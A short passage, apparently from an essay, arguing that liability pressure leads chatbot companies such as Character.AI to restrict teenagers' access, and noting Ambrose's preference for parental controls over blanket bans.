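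That restraint is weaker for users who generate little revenue but many lawsuits, such as teenagers. Ambrose objects to blanket bans on children's use of chatbots because they cut children off from useful tools, and prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. When Character.AI ended open-ended chats for minors, it removed a source of danger, but also something many of them had enjoyed or found comforting. Courts can award damages to families when a chatbot harms their child, but teenagers have no legal claim for losing access to a helpful one.
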